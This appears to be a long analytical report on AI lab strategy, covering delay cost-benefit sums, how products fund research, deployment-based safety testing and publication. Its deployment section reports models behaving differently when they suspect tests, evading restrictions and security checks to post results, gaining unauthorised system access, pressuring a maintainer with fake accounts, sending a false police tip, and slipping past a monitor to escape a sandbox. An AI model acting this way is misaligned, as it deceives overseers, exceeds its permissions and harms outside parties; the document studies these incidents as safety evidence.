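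AI isn't the only reason for young scientists to leave universities. Powell (2026), in *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S*, reported that fewer young American researchers of all kinds were planning academic careers, amid changes to funding and to policy on international students. These changes may explain some of the mathematicians' pessimism about jobs, but they are a poor explanation for a sudden loss of interest in mathematics itself over one summer.

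Keeping the models in the laboratory would not have spared these students, who were reacting partly to systems they couldn't use. If a company announces that its private model has solved a famous problem, young mathematicians will wonder what is left for them. A slower pace would have helped more, by giving universities time to decide what they want mathematicians to do and how to reward it. Mathematicians are still needed. On 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Somebody will have to turn the proof's 17 million lines of code into an explanation, and the students who are thinking of leaving have the most years to spend on it.

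### The price of a ten-year delay

A simple sum can put the gains and losses from waiting side by side. Suppose the whole field delays general AI by D years. The delay pays if

B + Δp·L > D·G

G is the benefit that general AI would bring in one year, so a delay of D years loses D·G. B is the extra benefit from specialised tools that developers build during the delay. Δp is the fall in the chance of an AI catastrophe, and L is the harm that catastrophe would cause.

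If everything is measured in years of general AI's benefit, G equals 1. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the extra tools are worth 4 years and that the world would lose 300 in a catastrophe. Hassabis's ten-year delay then loses 10 years and the tools make up for 4, so greater safety has to make up for the other 6. Since 6 divided by 300 is 0.02, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points, for example from 10% to below 8%.

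The table gives the cut needed when one input is half or twice its starting value.

| Input | Starting value | Cut needed if halved | Cut needed if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, yearly benefit of general AI | 1 | 0.3 points | 5.3 points |
| B, extra benefit from specialised tools | 4 | 2.7 points | 0.7 points |
| L, cost of a catastrophe | 300 | 4 points | 1 point |
| D, length of delay, with B changing in proportion | 10 years | 1 point | 4 points |

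Within this range, the answer is most sensitive to G, the yearly benefit of general AI. There is still little evidence about G, because the most impressive scientific results are in mathematics and medical results have barely begun to appear. The harm to young mathematicians should also be subtracted from G, though it is probably small compared with the benefits if AI does speed up medicine.

People disagree far more about L, however. Someone who thinks of a catastrophe as a very bad decade might set L at 30, and the delay would then have to cut the risk by 20 percentage points to be justified. Someone who fears human extinction and cares about future generations might set it at 3,000 or far higher. At 3,000, a cut of only 0.2 points would be enough, so almost any real improvement in safety would justify the delay.

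B matters less than Hassabis's argument suggests. It includes only tools that developers would not have built anyway, so AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome don't count towards it. Even a value of 4 may be too high, given how little AlphaFold 2 changed the total output of the biologists who used it. The delay would be justified on scientific grounds alone only if B exceeded 10, which means that the extra specialised tools would have to be worth more than the general AI they replaced. The case for a long delay therefore rests mainly on safety, although Hassabis often presents it as a way to get more science.

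Δp depends on what researchers do with the time. If Amodei is right that they could have learned little about controlling AI from the weak models of 2023, a delay that began then might have reduced the risk only very slightly, however long it lasted. Δp could even be negative, because the chance of catastrophe might rise if only careful developers waited. A larger L would then make the delay look worse.

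A short delay needs a much smaller reduction in risk to be worthwhile. With the same starting values, and B proportional to the length of the delay, each year of waiting has to cut the risk by only 0.2 points. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would have to cut it by 0.2 to 0.4 points, and researchers would spend that time on models capable enough to be informative.

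## Do products pay for research?

When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, it expected sales to help pay for its research. By 2025 its customers were paying $13 billion a year, but OpenAI spent all of that on running the business, leaving nothing for research. Anthropic's customers paid for almost all of its research in the first nine months of 2026. Products can therefore pay for frontier research, but for most of the past few years investors have paid for it, hoping the products would eventually make money.

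A laboratory can also operate without customers. Investors may fund it long before it has anything to sell, as they have with SSI. A rich parent company can cover the laboratory's costs, as Google does for DeepMind, or governments can, as they do for CERN.

### What OpenAI had left in 2025

A company has to pay the costs of earning its revenue before it can spend any of that revenue on research. With most software, another user costs the seller almost nothing. But every question to a chatbot takes computing time, so a busier chatbot costs more to run. The company must also pay for sales, advertising and administration. What customers contribute to research is whatever remains:

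contribution = revenue − cost of serving users − sales and marketing − administration

OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained audited figures for 2025 and the Financial Times verified them, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026). Zitron gives the 2024 figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*, published on Where's Your Ed At.

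| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.1 |
| Cost of revenue, including serving users | −2.7 | −7.5 |
| Sales and marketing | −1.1 | −5.7 |
| Administration | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| **Left for research** | **−1.0** | **−1.7** |
| Research and development | −7.8 | −19.2 |
| Operating result | −8.8 | −20.9 |

In 2025 OpenAI received $1.7 billion less from customers than it spent on the business that served them. Investors' money had to cover that gap and all $19.2 billion of research and development spending. Some of that spending probably went to product engineering, which companies usually count as development, so the amount spent on research in the ordinary sense was smaller.

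The shortfall fell from 26% of revenue in 2024 to 13% in 2025, and revenue has grown quickly since. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue in August 2026 at a rate of more than $40 billion a year. But the company's spending has grown too. *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) reports that it was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI can afford this because it raised $122 billion in March, in a round led by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank (Cape Fear Advisors, *OpenAI, adding it up*).

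### Experiments, training and serving users

Computing is the largest cost that research and products share. Developers use it to run experiments, train the models they release, and answer users' requests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, has estimated how OpenAI divides its computing among these uses.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and about $2 billion on serving users in 2024. These figures come partly from documents OpenAI showed investors that September, so they include forecasts for the last few months of the year. They also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

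Only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went to final training runs, which produced released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments at various scales, artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, where final runs took about 12% of research computing at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax.

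By 2025 serving users took a larger share of OpenAI's computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users that year. It also reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That implies it budgeted about $17 billion in 2025, including about $8 billion for research. The research figure in the leaked accounts is higher. Cape Fear Advisors reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main supplier of computing, $10.6 billion for research and development and $6.1 billion for costs of revenue.

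Although research got a smaller share, it still got far more computing than before. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total capacity more than quadrupled during 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Half of that is about three times what research would have had a year earlier. So serving hundreds of millions of people didn't deprive OpenAI's research of computing. The more serious complaint is that investors had to pay for both the products and the research.

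### Anthropic's first nine months of 2026

Until recently Anthropic was in much the same position. In 2025 it had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, spent $7.33 billion on computing alone, and made an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Kanchwala reports these figures in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, citing the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 ahead of its initial public offering.

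Anthropic's revenue then grew to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, but growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Over all nine months, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion, spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, and made an operating loss of $1.3 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that analyses technology businesses. The computing figure covers research as well as customers' requests, so it can't be used as a research budget. But the operating loss is all of Anthropic's costs minus its revenue, so customers paid for all but $1.3 billion of the research, whatever it cost.

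If Anthropic had used half of its computing for research, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, that half would have cost $9.4 billion, and customers would have paid for at least $8.1 billion of it. The actual share may be quite different, but customers clearly made a large contribution.

Anthropic did better still in cash terms, with its operations bringing in $6.6 billion more than they spent. This is partly because the operating loss includes shares given to staff and about $2 billion in charges for matching donations, neither of which used cash. Most of its much larger net loss of $104 billion arose because the notes it had sold to investors rose in value along with the company, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used surprisingly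 little of its investors' money.

Two or three good quarters are too few to show that this will last. The ratio of revenue to computing costs fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. Anthropic blamed the drop mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, and estimated that price cuts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. If competition keeps pushing prices down, customers may contribute less to research even while they use the models more.

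### Is SSI's research budget comparable?

Sutskever thinks a laboratory can do without a product business. In November 2025 he told Patel that SSI had raised $3 billion and that its computing power for research was closer to its rivals' than people might think. He said this was because other companies spend much of the money they raise on serving users, and their products also need engineers, salespeople and a lot of research into features.

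The gap between OpenAI's and SSI's research money shrinks when product spending is excluded, but it remains very large. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, excluding the cost of serving users. Even if half of that had gone to product features, the other half would have been more than three times what SSI had raised in total. Patel made a similar objection using a lower estimate of OpenAI's spending, and Sutskever replied that "it's a question of what you do with it".

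SSI now has more money. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) counts three rounds of funding: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. The total of $8 billion is about $160 million for each of SSI's roughly 50 staff, but it would have paid for only five months of OpenAI's research and development at the 2025 rate. If SSI spent all of it on computing over two years, it would spend $4 billion a year. OpenAI would spend about $25 billion on research computing in 2026 if it again divided its budget evenly.

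FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will have 0.25 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, a year after it released ChatGPT, and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If the forecast is right, SSI will have only slightly more power in 2028 than OpenAI had at the end of 2023, though it will have newer chips and no users to serve.

Sutskever's better argument is that important ideas don't need the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the current AI boom in 2012, used two graphics chips. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he thinks would be about two of today's. He also said that rivals spread their computing over many kinds of model and projects, whereas SSI can concentrate on a few.

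Patel asked how SSI would know which of 50 promising ideas was the next transformer. The transformer became the standard design only after researchers had tested it with more and more computing, and many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. OpenAI uses most of its research computing to find out what works, which supports Patel's point. SSI may well have enough money to discover something important, but it's much less likely to have enough to test as many ideas as OpenAI can, or to build the best system if everyone uses the same methods. Sutskever accepted that more computing helps with the latter.

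SSI hasn't produced any public evidence either way. By 25 November 2026 it had released no model, product or paper, though an investor had predicted a launch in August. FutureSearch gives it a 3% chance of releasing or announcing anything before the end of the year, and a 40% chance of still having shown the public nothing at the end of 2028.

### A rich parent and public money

DeepMind has the most computing of any laboratory that doesn't have to raise its own money. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind was using the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025, close to OpenAI's 1.7 million, although DeepMind's true figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million. At OpenAI's prices, that much computing would have cost about $15 billion in 2025, but Google may well pay less because it uses its own chips. DeepMind's total, like OpenAI's, covers serving users as well as research.

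Google could give DeepMind more computing power. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing, and Epoch AI doubts that their frontier laboratories use even half of it. The rest goes to cloud customers and the companies' other services. As part of Google, DeepMind doesn't need to persuade investors, but it has to compete with Google's other uses for the chips. Even Google can no longer pay for everything itself. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that the company planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected AI investment of the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for the year.

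OpenAI's research and development in 2025 cost about 13 times CERN's annual budget, which is around $1.5 billion. Governments have never funded civilian science on that scale through a single laboratory.

| Who pays | Example | Recent scale | What they expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Anthropic | $33.2 billion in nine months, slightly less than its costs | A useful product now |
| Investors, before any product | SSI | About $8 billion since 2024 | A profitable product later |
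| Parent company | Google DeepMind | Computing worth perhaps $15 billion in 2025 | Better products for the parent |
| Governments | CERN | About $1.5 billion a year | Published science |

A public laboratory would need much less money if it stayed behind the frontier. Denain and Wu report that in one year Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing and MiniMax $141 million. CERN's budget would cover either several times over. But companies behind the frontier can save money by learning from the leaders. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. A public laboratory could study general models cheaply in this way (preferably with permission), but only while somebody else paid to develop them. It couldn't replace the companies, which was the purpose of Hassabis's CERN for AI.

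### What else products bring, and what they cost

Products have helped OpenAI's research mainly by attracting investors. The $1 billion donors pledged in 2015 would have paid for less than three weeks of its research and development in 2025. The $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 is about 15 times SSI's total funding. SSI's funding is evidence that investors will back a famous researcher who has no product, but those investors might have offered much less before ChatGPT succeeded.

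Anthropic has also received much more from investors than from profitable sales. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion, more than eight times the cash the company's operations had generated in the previous nine months.

Products also help with staffing, because researchers can see millions of people using their work, and with data, because developers can learn from the tasks users bring. Some products are also research tools. Sacra reports that Anthropic's 15-person chip team uses Claude for engineering and design. Improvements made for paying programmers can therefore help the company's own projects.

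On the other hand, customers influence what researchers work on. Nobody has published how much of OpenAI's or Anthropic's research goes on product features, so Sutskever's claim that a lot of it does is hard to test. But customers pay Anthropic mainly for coding and office work. Although the company also sells tools to scientists, Sacra finds no sign that they bring in significant revenue. Science benefits when a general model trained for other purposes turns out to be good at scientific work, as happened in mathematics. A specialised tool with few paying users, like AlphaFold, would be difficult to justify on sales alone.

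Companies that sell products can also lose revenue by being cautious. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7–2.3 billion. That is more than its operating loss for the same period, so stricter enforcement could cost it a lot.

Anthropic's spending commitments put even more pressure on it to keep selling. Sacra puts the company's commitments for computing and other purchases at $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. That $69.8 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Tully reported that Anthropic can't cancel 70%, by value, of the computing contracts it listed in October, so it must pay for that computing even if it sells less than it expects.

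SSI has no customers, but Globes reported in August 2026 that some of its investors were thought to be pushing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. They can't withdraw money they have already given, but SSI will probably need more if it wants to train a model on the scale of its rivals'.

Anthropic might find it easier to delay new models than its commitments suggest. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice its commitments for the coming year, not counting salaries and other costs. It could also keep selling its existing models. The main danger is that customers would leave, since many companies already use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and move work to whichever is better. A delay would be harder for OpenAI, which expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027 and depends on investors continuing to believe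 in its next models.

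## Does real use reveal faults that laboratory tests miss?

OpenAI's main safety argument for iterative deployment is that customers expose faults its own tests miss. With rare faults, this is partly because customers run far more sessions than the developer can test. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million sessions. A developer that runs 10,000 tests before release has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. If customers then use the model for 10 million sessions, the fault will occur about ten times.

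### How much a clean test proves

If a fault has probability p in each session, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent sessions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in a million, this comes to 1% for 10,000 sessions and more than 99.99% for 10 million.

In practice the developer doesn't know p, only that it ran n tests and saw no failure. The usual approach is to find the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 10,000 clean tests, the developer can be 95% confident only that the fault occurs in fewer than 3 sessions in 10,000. A service with a million sessions a day could still have up to 300 failures daily. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need 3 million clean tests.

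The rule works only if the tests resemble a random sample of real use and the developer notices every failure. If the tests are all short questions, even ten million more of them would reveal little about what the model does nine hours into a programming task.

Skilled testers can do better than the rule suggests, because they search for faults deliberately. If their prompts make a one-in-a-million fault a thousand times more likely, it will appear about ten times in 10,000 tests. But the testers have to guess correctly where the faults are.

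In real use, somebody still has to find the ten failures among 10 million sessions. An automatic monitor that caught all ten but wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless sessions would also produce about 10,000 false alarms.

### What customers taught OpenAI

When OpenAI began selling GPT-3, it built its rules and detection systems around the risks it expected, particularly political disinformation. But in its 2022 review, OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on long articles. A trial with customers showed that the limit had little effect on violations, and the company came to think that short posts promoting misleading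 content might be a greater danger.

OpenAI's staff would probably not have discovered this misuse alone, since none of them had a reason to sell fake medicine. The company also found that academic tests often didn't reflect the misuse it was seeing, so it wrote new ones and built programs to recognise harmful text. It applied what it had learned from customers to later models by using those programs to clean their training data.

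But for most of that period, GPT-3 was in limited release, and only a few customers took part in the trial of longer texts. The GPT-3 lessons are good evidence that a developer needs outsiders, but they don't have to be the whole public.

GPT-4o's flattery of users is a better example of a fault that became obvious only after general release. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT, and it began to praise users excessively and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. Users complained loudly, and three days later OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

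OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update's test results had looked good and that the small group of users who tried it first had seemed to like it. None of the tests before launch specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

OpenAI had some warning from its expert testers, but it gave more weight to test scores and users' approval. A trial with users is a poor way to detect flattery, because people tend to like it. Users may also have helped cause the fault. OpenAI had started training the model partly on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. The public exposed the problem within three days, but OpenAI could have avoided it by listening to its testers before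 the release.

### Replaying old conversations

Before releasing a model, developers can now learn some of what its users would teach them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations between customers and an older model, replaces the older model's last reply with one from the new model, and searches the new replies for misbehaviour.

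In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to forecast how often models would misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4, the team finalised forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at how the released model behaved. Across the models studied, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, were right in 7 of 13.

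The method isn't yet reliable enough to replace a cautious release. Over all 20 categories, it was no more accurate on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but presents this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. But the method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI found in the ChatGPT conversations it examined, so the company could have discovered before the release at least some of what it learned from customers.

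The method can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, so it would almost certainly miss a fault that happens once in a million.

It also needs conversations with earlier customers, which a laboratory like SSI doesn't have, though it could use other people's. OpenAI repeated the exercise using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using its own recent data. A company with no products could therefore learn a fair amount from its competitors' users, as long as somebody published their conversations.

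### Models that suspect a test

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models can hardly tell them from real ones. GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost all of the material from some conventional tests. This matters because a model may behave better when it classes a conversation as a test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model able both to deceive people and to recognise tests could appear harmless in the laboratory and act differently after release.

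The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found that models now very often suspect that they are being tested. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Models don't always mention this suspicion. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of tests but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, while its predecessor identified 72% and mentioned it in 11%.

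The rule of three gives a rough idea of how much this could weaken the evidence from testing. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests without seeing a given fault, but the model suspects it is being tested in 96% of them, and its behaviour in those reveals nothing about real use. Only 400 informative tests remain, so the upper limit on the fault's rate rises from 0.03% to 0.75%, a factor of 25. The assumption that the suspected tests reveal nothing is pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it normally would.

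Whether real use reveals faults that laboratory tests miss varies from model to model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could finish by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. These results are tentative because they come from a quick experiment on a single task.

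Anthropic measures how often its models recognise tests but has published much less about how this affects their behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that a judge model linked an internal sign of test awareness to a choice the audited model made in 43% of the company's automated audits of Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those of Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether test awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

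Suspecting that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). In their recreation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

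For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think the scenario isn't real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better in the same scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of the test. Data from real use could help show which explanation is right.

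### A fault that staff found

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when employees began to use the model that had solved the unit distance problem. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and gave a limited number of staff access under monitoring. During this use, the model did some things that hadn't shown up in the company's existing tests.

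Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction and reported back to the user, but the new one often kept trying. In one case, a user told it to post its results only inside the company, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on an open website. The model spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions and posted the results there. In another case, it evaded a security check to try to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on.

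Each step in a sequence of actions can look acceptable on its own, so safeguards that approve or block single actions may miss the overall result. Tests made of short tasks may miss it too, because they end before the model can become persistent.

OpenAI paused access and made four changes. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, built a monitor that follows the whole course of the work and can stop it, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks to 20 July.

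This is probably the best recent example of learning from use, because the fault, the pause and the repair are all documented. OpenAI presents it as support for iterative deployment. It does support going step by step, but no customer was involved. A laboratory that never planned to sell anything could have gone through the same sequence, provided its staff used the model for real work and its managers were willing to withdraw it.

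The account comes only from OpenAI and contains few numbers. Several weeks without a serious failure may cover thousands of sessions or millions, and the rule of three would give very different upper limits on the failure rate in each case.

The pause also came too late to keep the posted results private. OpenAI quickly withdrew them, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one produced by an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak was harmless, and arguably useful to science, but OpenAI could not have undone a harmful leak either.

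The new safeguards depend on the monitor detecting what the model is doing, which is getting harder. 凤凰网科技 describes an AISI experiment in which researchers asked models to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. An early version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. But if models get better at avoiding monitors, developers will learn less from monitoring the same number of sessions.

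### Harms that feedback doesn't correct

OpenAI could correct the GPT-4o update quickly because the fault was easy to see, appeared within days and did most of its harm through conversations that the company controlled. Many harms appear more slowly. A model that flattered its users only slightly might distort their judgement over several years without anyone complaining. Users might even rate it highly, and a developer that trained on those ratings would make the flattery worse.

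Other harms go unnoticed even when the developer has a complete record. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts. The company noticed them in August while preparing records for the evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

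Anthropic then ran a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, while the three in the original search amount to about one in 47,000. All four happened in tests from a single supplier, where Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access but a configuration error had left it connected. The fault was rare overall because those conditions were rare, so the average over all transcripts would have greatly understated the risk when they occurred.

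A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or special permission, avoided limits on one of its own tools, and submitted forms it should not have submitted. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. It attributed most of them to the kind of persistence OpenAI had seen in its long-running model.

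According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but didn't mention submitting forms. On 18 July it used a Philadelphia police form to send a tip about an unsolved murder, suggesting that it had seen somebody in the area. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing sample content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

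Nobody at Anthropic noticed the false tip until 28 September, 72 days later. By most accounts, the company told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. That filter, which Anthropic did not control, prevented the harm.

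Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 the previous October, and this fault remained after nine months of wide use. One set of the company's early safety tests used extreme scenarios, none of which resembled an ordinary web form. Willison quoted Anthropic's statement that it didn't trust the results of that set, because the model had clearly recognised the scenarios as tests.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it is sure its monitoring can catch such behaviour. It has also built software that blocked every reported case when the company tested it. These are sensible repairs, but they came after the company's models had acted on other people's systems. The Philadelphia police had not agreed to take part in a test, and they could not have known that a model had written the tip until Anthropic contacted them.

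Careful outside testers can have the same problem, as AISI's incident with Mythos 5 showed. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. AISI resumed most of its testing around the beginning of October.

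Having many users does not help with a failure that cannot be undone. If a fault produced wrong answers, ten cases in 10 million sessions would be enough for a developer to find and repair it. If a fault led to the release of a dangerous pathogen, even one case would be too many, and more users would only make it happen sooner. For faults of that kind, developers have to rely on tests in secure conditions, despite the weaknesses of those tests, and not use the model if the results are inconclusive.

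### How much of this needs the public?

A developer can observe a model in millions of sessions without a general release. If 5,000 employees each ran 20 sessions a day, they would produce 3 million sessions in a month. If a fault never appeared in those sessions, that would suggest it occurs in at most about one session in a million. A limited release to 100,000 people, each using the model ten times a day, would produce 10 million sessions in ten days. These figures are only illustrations, but the largest developers could reach similar numbers. OpenAI has already used 120,000 of its employees' sessions with GPT-5.4 to predict how coding agents based on GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company.

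The public is valuable mainly for its variety. Staff at an AI company are mostly technical, fairly well informed about AI and not trying to defraud anyone. They are well placed to find faults in a programming agent because they give it long, difficult work and can read what it did. They are much less likely to find out how a model affects a lonely teenager or how a seller of fake medicine would use it. The developer can fill some of these gaps by recruiting outside testers unlike its own staff, but it can't recruit people for uses that nobody has thought of.

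A general release is most useful for discovering that a kind of fault exists. Once the fault is known, the developer can usually write a test for it. OpenAI needed real use to discover medical spam, and perhaps needed the uproar over GPT-4o to take flattery seriously, but it can test for flattery without releasing another flattering model. Developers should therefore learn less about familiar faults from each release than from the one before, unless the new model can do something new. Agents that work for days do have new abilities, and in 2026 staff and testers found many of the resulting problems before or without a general release. Companies choose what to publish, though, so they may have learned other things from customers in 2026 without disclosing them.

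A few effects exist only when very many people use a model. In 2022 OpenAI gave the example of automated copywriting, which can help the people who sell the text while making public information worse for everyone else. OpenAI had also heard of customers creating some jobs and eliminating others, but after nearly two years of sales it still lacked a good understanding of the net effect on jobs. No laboratory or limited release could have shown that effect in full. The general release that followed made it possible to study the effect, but only at a scale where a developer can no longer easily reverse it.

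## What publishing methods and results does for science and for misuse

Customers can expose a model's faults without knowing how it was built, but scientists need the findings and methods to check a discovery or build on it. A published method may also help people who want to do harm. Whether delaying publication is worthwhile depends mostly on whether anyone can use the time to prepare a defence.

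### What other scientists do with published work

When DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, they published neither its code nor its weights. Other researchers could use it only through a website. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* reports that biologists were emailing one another within an hour to complain that they couldn't test or reproduce the claims, and that more than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter. According to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), the signatories objected that they couldn't test or use the software on a large scale.

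DeepMind's stated reason was that it wanted to balance researchers' access against its business interests, since Isomorphic was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs, according to *Nature*, as quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to give biosecurity as a reason, but ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that DeepMind had never explicitly given that reason.

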